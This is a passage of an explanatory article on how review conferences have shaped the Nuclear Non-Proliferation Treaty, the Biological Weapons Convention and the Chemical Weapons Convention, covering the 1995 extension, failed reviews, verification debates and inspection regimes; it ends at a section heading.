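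Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, as promised. It has not entered into force, because all 44 listed states with nuclear technology must ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. Talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons have not produced a treaty. The parties also agreed that a state without recognised nuclear weapons should accept inspection of all its nuclear material before receiving new supplies. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) notes that many suppliers ignored this condition for India after the United States proposed wider nuclear cooperation with the country in 2005.

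The Middle East zone does not exist. Three of the states in the region that were outside the NPT in May 1995 (Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates) joined within two years. Israel, the main reason the Arab states had sought the resolution, did not.

### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Critics of the 1995 bargain say the non-nuclear states gave up their only leverage over the nuclear powers for promises they could not enforce. The timing supports them. The nuclear powers made concessions in the weeks before the decision, and China postponed a test until the conference was over. The US Defense Department reportedly had permission to argue for allowing small tests under a future test ban, but only after the extension was secured. Du Preez, whose government did much to make the deal possible, accepts that permanence eroded the leverage Article X provided.

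Later events complicate this account. In August and September 1995, when the NPT was already permanent, the United States, France and Britain agreed that the test ban should cover explosions of any size. The Acronym Institute attributes France's shift, which the approaching extension decision had not brought about, largely to the worldwide protest against its tests.

The leverage was also hard to use. A threat to let the treaty lapse works only if the states making it can tolerate the result, and most of them would have lost a good deal. Their neighbours would have been free to build nuclear weapons, and they might have found it harder to buy civil nuclear technology. Rauf and Johnson conclude that most governments had decided for their own reasons that their security required a permanent treaty or something close to it, and the nuclear powers could see this.

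Supporters of permanence say it prevented a dangerous period of hedging, in which states prepare for a treaty's end by moving closer to a bomb. Graham described this danger in 1989. The argument is strongest against a single further term with a known end. It is much weaker against Indonesia's proposal, since a treaty that renews itself gives states little reason to hedge. But such a treaty also gives them little leverage over the nuclear powers, which would know that ending it required a majority to vote against a treaty most members wanted. Leverage and hedging both come from doubt about whether the treaty will survive, so it is hard to have much of one without the other.

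Withdrawal is the one legal threat that non-nuclear states kept. Dhanapala and Rydell warn that a majority dissatisfied with the nuclear powers' record could leave even if they didn't want nuclear weapons. But a state that withdraws alone loses the treaty's protection and attracts suspicion about its motives, whereas in 1995 it could bargain as part of a group at a meeting that everyone had to attend.

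### A second decision in 2020

With rolling 25-year terms, the parties would next have decided whether to renew the treaty in 2020. The pandemic delayed that year's review conference until August 2022. Because the conference failed, Du Preez thinks renewing the treaty there might have been impossible.

That depends heavily on the version. Under Indonesia's proposal, a deadlock would have renewed the treaty until 2045. Under the version that required a positive vote, an extension would have needed only a majority, or 96 of about 190 parties, rather than the consensus that allowed Russia to block the 2022 document. Since nearly all the parties still valued the treaty, supporters could probably have found the votes. They might have had to make new promises on disarmament or the Middle East to win them, which is what advocates of rolling terms wanted.

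The delay could have caused more trouble. The second term would have ended in 2020, more than two years before the parties could meet. If each new term required a positive vote, the parties would have had to rely on Graham's view that the treaty continues until they decide otherwise. In 1995 they had relied on that view for about two months, when a decision was close. During the longer delay, a government that wanted to leave could have claimed that the treaty had already expired, without giving notice or explaining which extraordinary events had forced it to leave.

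## Have the Non-Proliferation Treaty's reviews changed what states must do?

Reviews of the NPT have not changed what the treaty legally requires of any party. Its members have held eleven review conferences since 1975, and only the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent settled a legal question. The other results are political promises. Governments kept some, mainly those that matched their existing plans, and dropped others within two years.

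### How a review cycle runs

A review cycle normally takes five years. In each of the three years before a conference, a Preparatory Committee open to all parties meets for ten working days. Its third meeting should agree on recommendations for the conference, but often doesn't. The 2014 meeting failed to agree on any, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations*, from the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will, reports the same outcome in 2025.

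The conference lasts four weeks. After about a week of opening speeches, delegates divide into three main committees, on disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. Smaller subsidiary bodies take up difficult subjects such as the Middle East. MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains that each committee chair drafts a report, which the conference president uses to prepare a final document. In 2010 the president released his first full draft three days before the end and revised it once.

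The 2026 president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, reversed the order by circulating his own short draft early and asking the committees to refine it. Delegates responded with a great many amendments, according to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026). One version had 93 operative paragraphs, but the next, which Viet issued the day before the conference ended, had 45.

Procedure can take up much of a four-week review conference. In 2005 delegates had no agenda until the tenth day, and they settled how to divide their time among the committees only nine days before the end.

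### Eleven conferences

| Year | Did the parties agree on a substantive final document? | Main new commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | Little beyond general calls to carry out the treaty |
| 1980 | No | None |
| 1985 | Yes | Encouragement to help parties whose inspected nuclear facilities come under attack |
| 1990 | No | None |
| 1995 | In part: three decisions and a resolution, but no review of the treaty's operation | Permanent duration, stronger reviews, disarmament principles and a Middle East zone |
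| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | None |
| 2010 | In part: they adopted the action plan but only took note of the review | 64 actions and a conference on the Middle East zone |
| 2015 | No | None |
| 2022 | No | None, apart from a working group on improving the reviews |
| 2026 | No | None |

Published counts of successful conferences differ because two had partial results. The United Nations' *2015 Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* lists 1995 as a failure and 2010 as a success, whereas Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* counts 1995 as a success.

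Failed conferences still produce some agreement. Stoiber (2003), in *The Evolution of NPT Review Conference Final Documents, 1975–2000*, points out that their committees left many paragraphs free of the brackets that usually mark disputed wording. In 1980 the conference president reported almost complete unanimity on inspections and peaceful nuclear technology, though not on disarmament. But a government may accept one paragraph only because it expects to get another in return, so a lack of brackets is weak evidence that it would have accepted the paragraph on its own.

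### The thirteen steps of 2000

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The NPT over time* says the final document of 2000 owed much to the New Agenda Coalition, a group of middle powers. The sixth of the document's thirteen steps, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026), goes further than the duty to negotiate on disarmament in Article VI. In that step, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals completely, though they set no date.

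Several other steps concerned projects already under way, some of which soon collapsed. Step seven called for the START II treaty on American and Russian strategic weapons to enter into force, for a START III to follow, and for the two countries to preserve the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect, and the two countries never concluded START III. Step eight called for the IAEA to check surplus American and Russian weapons material, but the two governments abandoned that plan in 2002.

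The first step was to bring the nuclear test-ban treaty into force. By the 2000 conference 28 of the 44 states that must ratify it had done so, and by the 2010 conference 35 had. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine holdouts, so the total is 35 again. Step two was to refrain from nuclear tests. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a test since 1996, but all of them had stopped before they agreed to this step. The aim of step three was a treaty within five years to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body responsible for negotiating it, has never started.

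Some governments also disowned the steps. Stoiber records that in 2003 the American delegation said its government did not consider itself bound by everything in the 2000 document. Two years later a nuclear-weapon state refused to let the agenda mention the 2000 outcome, which started the procedural dispute at the 2005 conference. But in 2010 the parties reaffirmed the "continued validity" of all the steps, even though the ABM Treaty had ended eight years earlier.

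### The action plan of 2010

The 2010 plan contains 22 actions on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful nuclear energy, along with separate measures on the Middle East. Many of the actions are worded so loosely that a government could hardly break them. In Action 16, for example, the nuclear-weapon states "are encouraged to commit to declare, as appropriate" material they no longer need for weapons.

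Other actions were specific enough to check. The United States and Russia promised to seek the early entry into force of New START, and it took effect in 2011. But they had signed it a month before the conference, so the plan endorsed an existing deal. The plan also encouraged them to discuss deeper cuts, but they never agreed on a successor treaty.

The plan asked the nuclear-weapon states to report in 2014 on their disarmament efforts, and all five did. Hartwell and Spilman (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*, note that the reports were hard to compare because they differed so much in structure and detail. The plan had encouraged the five to agree on a standard form, and other governments were still asking for one in 2026.

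Some arsenals shrank. The American stockpile fell from 5,113 warheads in September 2009 to 3,750 in September 2020, according to official figures that Hartwell and Spilman cite. This is hard to credit to the reviews, because neither the 2000 steps nor the 2010 plan set a numerical target and the United States had its own reasons for retiring old weapons. China, which made the same promises, is now expanding its arsenal.

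The UN secretary-general and the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution were to convene a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction. They never did, and Egypt walked out of the 2013 preparatory meeting in protest. In Action 64 the parties called on all states to respect an earlier IAEA decision against armed attacks on nuclear installations. The United States has since joined Israel in attacking inspected nuclear facilities in Iran.

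One success involved a different treaty. The plan called for governments to ratify an amendment to the convention on guarding nuclear material, and the amendment entered into force in 2016. Pressure to ratify came from a series of summits on nuclear security as well as from the NPT review.

Reaching Critical Will judges fulfilment of the plan "significantly lacking", particularly on disarmament. The group campaigns for disarmament, but the record supports its judgment on that subject. Governments mostly kept the promises that they could carry out alone or had already negotiated elsewhere.

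### Why the promises never became treaty law

Turning any of these promises into treaty obligations would normally require an amendment. Any party can propose one, and the United States, Russia and Britain, as the treaty's depositaries, must call a conference on it if a third of the parties ask. Under Article VIII.2, a majority of all the parties, currently 96 of 191, must approve the change. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal was circulated.

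The parties have never amended the NPT. Each party on the 35-member IAEA Board of Governors can veto an amendment, which gives more than thirty governments a veto. An amendment takes effect only after a majority of the parties have ratified it, including all the states with a veto. An amendment to make the test-ban step binding, for instance, would have needed the consent of the US Senate, which had rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999.

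The parties can more easily agree on how to interpret the existing text than change it. Governments disagree about how far final documents interpret the treaty, and in 2003 Cuba, unlike the United States, described parts of the 2000 final document as binding on everyone. Stoiber thinks that consensus language has at least some legal effect as a statement of what the treaty means. That argument applies only to passages that interpret the treaty, and much of the thirteen steps does not. For example, a call to bring START II into force doesn't clarify any word in Article VI.

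### Tighter inspections without an amendment

States' obligations have changed most on inspections, and the main change came through the IAEA. Under the standard agreement from the early 1970s, inspectors mostly account for nuclear material at facilities a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under inspection. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for supplementary agreements. A state that accepts one must supply more information, admit inspectors to more places at short notice and let them take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

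Each state concludes its own protocol with the IAEA, and the protocol is legally binding once in force. Governments that wanted stronger inspections could therefore accept them without waiting for those that did not. By the 2010 review, 102 states were applying protocols.

At the 1995 review conference, the parties called for the IAEA to be better able to detect undeclared activities, which gave political backing to work the agency had begun two years earlier. Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept inspections in accordance with "the Agency's safeguards system". Stoiber argued that if a review's final document declared that this phrase now included the Additional Protocol, the declaration would carry legal weight and might oblige every non-nuclear party to accept a protocol. He also warned that a failed attempt to adopt such a declaration could be taken as evidence that the parties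 rejected this reading.

The 2010 review conference did not require states to conclude an additional protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement would not accept draft language on making the protocol universal, so the action plan only "encourages" states to conclude one. The accompanying review describes the choice as each state's sovereign decision. As a result, inspectors lack this wider access in some countries where other governments most want inspections. Iran, for example, signed a protocol in 2003 but has never ratified it.

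### Reforming the reviews in 2026

Non-nuclear states must accept inspections, but the treaty has no comparable way of checking whether the nuclear powers are disarming. The main reform proposals before the 2026 conference were meant to narrow this gap by having the nuclear powers present national reports and answer questions about them. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted the reports to include the numbers of warheads and delivery vehicles, as well as stocks of military nuclear material. The European Union and France proposed sessions in which other governments and civil society groups could discuss the reports. A working group had considered similar ideas in 2023, but China, Russia and Iran rejected its chair's draft recommendations.

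Under the plan in Viet's third revision, every nuclear-weapon state would have had a session on its national report at each review conference, and the UN's disarmament office would have collected questions in advance. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, called this the most concrete element of the draft. Viet weakened it within a day. The final version applied only to the next cycle, dropped the requirement for interactive discussion and moved the presentations to a "private plenary".

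Even that version failed with the rest of the document, amid a dispute between the United States and Iran. The United States then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Japan supported this, but Russia objected and China refused to take one part out of a package. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), however, the proposal came from Viet, and Iran also blocked it.

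The Netherlands and other states proposed shortening the review cycle, with two preparatory meetings instead of three and a conference in 2030. They presented the proposal the day before the 2026 conference ended and did not find enough support, so the next review will be in 2031, after preparatory meetings in 2028, 2029 and 2030. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, calls it the Thirteenth Review Conference, but it will be the twelfth. The IAEA's *NPT Review Conferences* lists the 2015 meeting as the ninth, which makes 2022 the tenth and 2026 the eleventh.

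It is uncertain how much the reporting plan would have achieved, since a question session does not limit anyone's arsenal. Hartwell and Spilman argue that dialogue is useful because it is hard to judge a government's intentions from figures alone. The British government, which would have had to answer questions itself, funded their study.

### Does a failed review matter?

After the 2026 conference closed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters that the treaty's legal obligations remained. Some observers go further and argue that the NPT does not need final documents, because its daily technical work continues without them. They can point to the 1990 conference, which failed five years before the parties made the treaty permanent. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in 2003, less than three years after the parties adopted the thirteen steps.

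Elbahtimy calls this argument "self-soothing". He thinks a treaty's strength depends on its political authority and on whether its members continue to accept and invest in it. Three failures in a row, which had never happened before, suggest to him that the parties no longer agree on what the treaty is for or how to sustain it. Nakamitsu also urged governments to take the failures "very seriously".

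The failed reviews may be a symptom of the treaty's weakness and not, as Elbahtimy argues, a cause of it. If governments disagree as deeply as he says, a compromise text would not have reconciled them. He also reports that many of the treaty's traditional supporters had become indifferent to the final draft because it was so weak. There is some evidence that non-nuclear states have put their efforts elsewhere. In 2017, two years after a failed review, 122 of them voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. But the campaign behind it was already growing in 2012, so the failure can at most have hastened it.

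Review conferences can succeed even when relations between the great powers are poor. Chatham House points to 1985, when nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had recently bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to get a final document.

The clearest effect of the recent failures is that the agreed commitments are going out of date. The 2026 draft would have reaffirmed those of 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), but it would have added little on disarmament. The parties' most recent agreed plan still dates from 2010 and will be twenty-one years old when they next meet to review the treaty. It calls for the full implementation of New START, which is no longer in force.

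## Did reviews and the meetings between them strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no inspectors and no permanent organisation, so it left more work to its reviews than the NPT did. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, about laboratories in Ukraine that the United States had helped to fund, and the Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

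At nine review conferences since 1980, the parties have clarified what the convention bans and promised to share information about their laboratories. They have never agreed on a way to verify the ban, though they spent more than six years negotiating one.

Since the convention requires only one review, each conference has usually scheduled the next. In 2016, for example, the parties decided that the ninth conference should meet "not later than 2021", a decision reprinted in the United Nations' final document of that conference. The pandemic delayed the meeting until November 2022. In December 2025, delegates were still discussing whether to make the five-year interval between conferences a formal rule, according to independent observer Richard Guthrie's series of conference reports, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2025).

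### Clarifying the ban

An amendment to the BWC takes effect when a majority of the parties accept it, and it binds only those that do. The parties have never adopted one, but they have recorded shared interpretations in the final documents of their review conferences. *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) lists these "additional understandings and agreements" among the purposes of a review.

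The convention's drafting made this easier because it doesn't rely on a list of banned germs. Under what specialists call the *general purpose criterion*, it prohibits every biological agent or toxin unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as making vaccines, and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. As CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, the ban therefore covers pathogens that nobody has discovered yet. A virus designed on a computer can't escape the BWC through a definition, as the rocket-launched glider escaped the imaginary missile treaty. In 1986 the second review conference confirmed that the convention applies to artificially created agents as well as natural ones.

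Another gap was that the main prohibition, in Article I, covers developing, making and stockpiling biological weapons but doesn't mention using them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned their use in war, but many governments had reserved a right to retaliate in kind. In 1996 Iran proposed an amendment to add the word "use". The fourth review conference instead declared that using biological weapons would violate Article I, since nobody can use a weapon without first possessing it. The conference's *Final Document* also specifies that any state joining later should have finished destroying its weapons by then.

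The reviews of 1986 and 1991 also made the vague duty to consult somewhat more concrete. Any party can now call a formal meeting of all the others about a suspected violation. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest, and Russia did so in 2022 before it went to the Security Council, but neither meeting settled the dispute.

### Declarations and a small office

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as *confidence-building measures*, on subjects such as high-containment laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The 1991 conference added vaccine plants, biological defence programmes and any past weapons work. The parties last revised the forms in 2011. The declarations are only politically binding, though the 1986 wording, that the parties "are to implement" them, sounds stronger.

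Participation has been poor but is improving. Governments submitted 106 declarations in 2023, the first time the total reached 100, and 113 in 2024. In 2025 they had submitted 117 by 9 December, a record for the sixth year running. Even so, only 62 per cent of the 189 parties had taken part, almost forty years after the system began.

CBW Events reports broad agreement that the declarations are not detailed enough to show whether a state is complying. They also depend on honesty, and the Soviet Union took part in the exchange from its first years while running a very large secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Honest governments probably gain more from the exchange, because officials who fill in the forms have to find out which laboratories their country has and talk to ministries they seldom deal with.

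The convention had no staff of its own until the 2006 review conference created the Implementation Support Unit within the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. According to the Stockholm institute SIPRI, its tasks include running meetings, handling the declarations and encouraging more states to join. The unit began with three people and the 2022 conference added one post, while the chemical weapons treaty's organisation employs several hundred. The unit's mandate expires at the next review conference unless that conference renews it. The convention had 155 member states in December 2006, by the count of the campaign network BWPP, and membership has grown since, but it is hard to know how many of the newcomers joined because of the unit.

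### The verification protocol

In 1991 the third review conference asked government experts whether verification was technically possible. The experts, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including satellite images and on-site inspections. They found that no single measure could reliably distinguish banned work from permitted work, but combinations could help. A majority of the parties then requested a special conference, which in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument.

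By spring 2001 the group's chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and factories. A new organisation would have made a limited number of visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that redrafting could not fix it. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a state determined to cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first argument had some merit. A fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a state can keep a tiny seed culture instead of a stockpile, so inspectors have little to count. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far stronger powers than the protocol offered, yet they took four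 years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. Iraq had claimed that one of the sites, Al Hakam, produced animal feed.

Supporters of the protocol could cite the same case. Inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and Iraq failed to explain the difference. Even if visits can't prove that a state is complying, they may force a violator to maintain a complicated lie. But the inspectors in Iraq could go almost anywhere, while the protocol's visits would have been few and arranged in advance.

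The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. CBW Events notes that several delegates wanted to continue without the United States. Inspections under the NPT spread this way, with each state signing an agreement when it was ready. But a protocol without the Americans would have left out the largest biotechnology industry, and other governments might have hesitated to open their own companies to visits that American competitors avoided.

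The fifth review conference opened that November. On the morning of its last day, 7 December, the drafting committee's chairman released a draft final declaration with some passages still in dispute. Estimates of how much delegates had settled ranged from 75 to 95 per cent. That afternoon the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. Many governments, including close American allies, would not accept this, and the conference suspended itself for a year to avoid a complete failure.

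### Meetings that could discuss but not decide

When delegates returned in November 2002, they dropped the declaration and agreed on an *intersessional work programme*, a series of yearly expert and diplomatic meetings before the next review. Delegates were to "discuss, and promote common understanding and effective action" on listed topics, which did not include verification. The next review conference would decide on any further steps.

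| Programme | Main topics | What the next review conference agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Criminal laws; security of dangerous germs; disease surveillance and investigation of alleged attacks; codes of conduct for scientists | 2006: the Implementation Support Unit and a second programme |
| 2007–2010 | National laws; laboratory safety; disease surveillance; help after an attack | 2011: revised declaration forms, a database of offers and requests for assistance, and a third programme |
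| 2012–2015 | Scientific developments; cooperation; national laws; declarations; help after an attack | 2016: no new programme, though the 2017 annual meeting adopted one |
| 2018–2020 (finished in 2021) | The same subjects, plus strengthening the convention's institutions | 2022: a working group on strengthening the convention |

The results in the last column are modest, and the meetings were only partly responsible for them. The meetings were probably most useful to officials who were writing their countries' first laws on biological weapons and could learn from countries that already had some. They also kept scientists and diplomats in contact when there would probably have been no meetings otherwise.

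Codes of conduct for scientists show how slowly discussion led to decisions. The parties devoted their 2005 meetings to the subject. Researchers later wrote model principles, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The United States called for endorsing them at the 2022 review conference but refused to endorse them in December 2025. In August 2026, delegates were arguing over whether to "acknowledge" the guidelines, as China wanted, to "take note" of them or to leave them out.

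Governments have never agreed on what an annual meeting may decide. Some insist that only a review conference can take decisions. Others argue that a review conference can delegate any of its powers, as the 2016 conference did when it left the next work programme to the following year's meeting. One participant in the 2025 talks asked why governments should trust the same people to make the right decisions only once every five years. Governments that want to reserve decisions for review conferences may simply want to face pressure less often, because they don't have to block proposals at an annual meeting that has no power to adopt them.

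Under the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, by contrast, a country that cannot clear its mined land within the ten-year limit must request more time, and an annual meeting or a review conference decides on the request, by majority vote if necessary. A small committee of parties studies the request first and often gets the country to improve its plan. The experts' work is therefore used within months.

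The VEREX experts answered a question that the BWC's parties intended to act on, and within a year of their report a special conference had opened negotiations. After 2002 the parties set aside the dispute over verification and discussed subjects that required no decision soon. For most of the next twenty years, they held meetings instead of making a decision on verification.

### The working group of 2022

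The ninth review conference returned verification to the agenda. Its final document, approved on 16 December 2022, created a working group to develop specific measures, which the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* describes as "possibly legally binding". The group covers seven areas: international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for victims of an attack, and the convention's organisation and finances. It must also recommend how to establish two permanent bodies, which diplomats call *mechanisms*.

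The first mechanism would review new science and advise the parties on it. Article XII requires review conferences to take scientific developments into account, but many governments have concluded that a brief look every five years is too slow. The second would help poorer countries obtain equipment, training and expertise for peaceful biology. Neither is likely to pass without the other, because some governments care mainly about security and others about development.

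By late 2024, most delegations wanted a special conference in 2025 to set up both mechanisms while work on the remaining subjects continued. CBW Events' *Approaching the endgame, but an abrupt halt to consultations* (2024) reports that Russia objected in a closed meeting on the evening of 12 December and the consultations stopped. By custom, delegates don't publicly name a state that objects in private, and UNODA's yearbook mentions only "one State party".

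Russia based its argument on paragraph 16 of the 2022 decisions, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). It requires the group to adopt a report by consensus "at the completion of its work" and submit it to a review or special conference. Russia held that this also applied to the mechanisms, so they had to wait until the group had finished everything else. The paragraph does refer to a single report at the end, but other paragraphs deal with the mechanisms separately. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, disagreed with Russia's reading.

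The next morning the group's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that mechanisms delayed in this way would be "born old". CBW Events' *Fifth Session closure* (2024) contains his full speech. Britain, speaking also for the United States, said both countries would convene a special conference if a majority of the parties, then 94 of 187, asked for one. Only 39 members, mostly European, sponsored a paper rejecting Russia's interpretation, and no conference followed. The rules also allow a vote, but the parties have never held one.

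### Agreement on 93.5 per cent of a text

Since then the parties have been negotiating a single report. In December 2025 they worked through Meyer's 29-page draft paragraph by paragraph. One day they spent six hours on about a page and a half, and by Friday evening they had reached page 21. They added a session in February 2026 by taking a week from the one planned for August.

The annual meetings have almost stopped functioning. The 2022 conference set aside three days a year for them, according to UNODA's *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). In 2023, 2024 and 2025, Russia's objections over the role of observers, such as international organisations and campaign groups, prevented any substantive discussion. CBW Events' *A minimal MSP and some reflections on the 2024 BWC meetings* (2024) calculates that the 2024 meeting used about 25 minutes of its eighteen scheduled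 hours.

The working group did better in August 2026. Delegates agreed that the science body should report every year and compile its findings for each review conference, and they settled most of the text on what future verification talks should cover. By the end, they had accepted 93.5 per cent of the draft report, counting passages agreed only informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

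That figure is a poor measure of how close they are to a result. Delegates accept each paragraph assuming they will later accept the whole report, and if the report fails, they can change their minds. The 2001 conference failed to adopt a declaration that may have been just as close to complete. The unsettled passages also include some of the oldest disputes. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* singles out export controls, where some governments want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep their right to refuse a sale.

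In February 2026 delegates also debated a question that resembles the argument over the NPT's duration. Some wanted the two mechanisms to need renewal at each review conference, while others wanted them to continue until a review conference ended them. In 1995 the choice between such rules determined which side needed a majority. Decisions under the Biological Weapons Convention need consensus, so a single state could end a mechanism under the first rule by refusing to renew it, or preserve it under the second by refusing to end it. The first rule would make the science body especially fragile, because review conferences fail most easily when relations are bad.

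Even a successful report would not create a verification system. Under the draft, the 2027 review conference would set up another working group to study compliance and verification. At one stage, the plan was for that group to meet twenty days a year until the following review. Some delegates at the December 2025 session estimated that a new organisation for the convention would take a decade or more, even if legal negotiations began at once. The chair has warned that some decisions could wait until 2032 unless the 2027 conference is able to put them into effect immediately.

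The working group has one scheduled session left, from 7 to 11 December 2026. Bencini, who remains optimistic, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and that they would be back where they were in 2021. Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks after a failure. Some delegates are already wondering privately whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol, which covers the use of biological weapons and could support investigations of alleged attacks. The protocol has no article on peaceful cooperation, so the move would avoid the linkage between science advice and development aid, but the ban on developing and stockpiling the weapons would remain unverified.

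The annual meeting of 14 to 16 December is supposed to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Scheduling is the only kind of decision that the last three annual meetings made.

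## How did the Chemical Weapons Convention change as stockpiles were destroyed?

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has inspectors, a permanent organisation and yearly meetings that can take decisions. Most of its large changes came from those meetings. In 2018 its members voted to let investigators name the users of chemical weapons in Syria, and they later voted to suspend Syria's rights and to restrict the chemicals that police may spray. The 2018 and 2023 review conferences ended without an agreed final document.

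### A ban with its own inspectorate

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Like the biological treaty, it covers any toxic chemical unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose. Governments that owned chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them in front of inspectors. Eight governments declared and destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

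The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW's 193 member states meet each year as the Conference of the States Parties, which elects a 41-member Executive Council (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). If the conference can't reach consensus on a substantive matter, its chair must delay the vote for 24 hours and keep looking for agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Abstentions don't count, unlike in the NPT decision of 1995.

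OPCW inspectors also visit ordinary chemical companies, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have peaceful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The convention sorts such chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and the parties can change these without a formal amendment. A change recommended by the Executive Council takes effect unless a party objects, in which case the annual conference decides.

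The parties first changed the convention's schedules in November 2019, a year after a failed review conference. They added the nerve agents known as novichoks, which Britain accuses Russia of using in a 2018 attack in Britain. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) called the change an important decision and noted that the parties had made it by consensus.

### What the five reviews settled

The first review conference met for two weeks in April and May 2003. Many governments had joined the convention without passing the laws needed to enforce it at home. The parties agreed by consensus to draw up action plans on national laws and on persuading the remaining states to join. The annual conference and the Executive Council adopted those plans in October.

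In April 2008 delegates again agreed on a report, which covered destruction, industry inspections and peaceful cooperation. They did not settle a question Switzerland had raised about incapacitating chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces had pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 100 hostages. The convention permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether that includes such drugs.

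The third review conference, in April 2013, was the last to reach consensus. In its report, the parties expressed concern about the possible use of chemical weapons in Syria, which had not yet joined the convention. That August a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the American estimate, and Syria joined within weeks under threat of air strikes. On 27 September the Executive Council set a timetable for destroying Syria's weapons by mid-2014. The UN Security Council authorised other countries to take the chemicals abroad despite the convention's ban on transferring chemical weapons. The parties improvised these arrangements within six months of the review conference, which had made no plan for them.

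The fourth review conference met in November 2018, five months after the vote on identifying attackers. Delegates could not agree on how to describe Syria's conduct or the new investigations, so the chair issued his own summary.

By the fifth review conference, in May 2023, the last declared weapons were almost gone, and many governments wanted the five-day meeting to give guidance on what the OPCW should do next. According to CBW Events, the chair appointed four diplomats to look for compromises on how the organisation was run, industry inspections, the threat of chemical attacks and the attendance of campaign groups. On the first day the parties also held a secret ballot for two vice-chairs from eastern Europe. Lithuania received 91 votes and North Macedonia 86, while Russia lost with 45.

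Russia and Syria blocked the review conference's draft final document because they objected to any mention of Syria's use of chemical weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus*. OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023) records that the parties adopted only a factual account of the proceedings. France read a joint statement for more than 70 parties and Russia read one for eleven; the State of Palestine endorsed both.

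The chair attributed the failure to a lack of time. The Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's *The Pursuit of Consensus* (2023) disputes this, noting that recent reviews of the nuclear and biological treaties had failed after four and three weeks respectively. Its argument is stronger because Russia and Syria objected to the subject itself, and more days would not have removed it from the agenda.

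### After the last declared weapon

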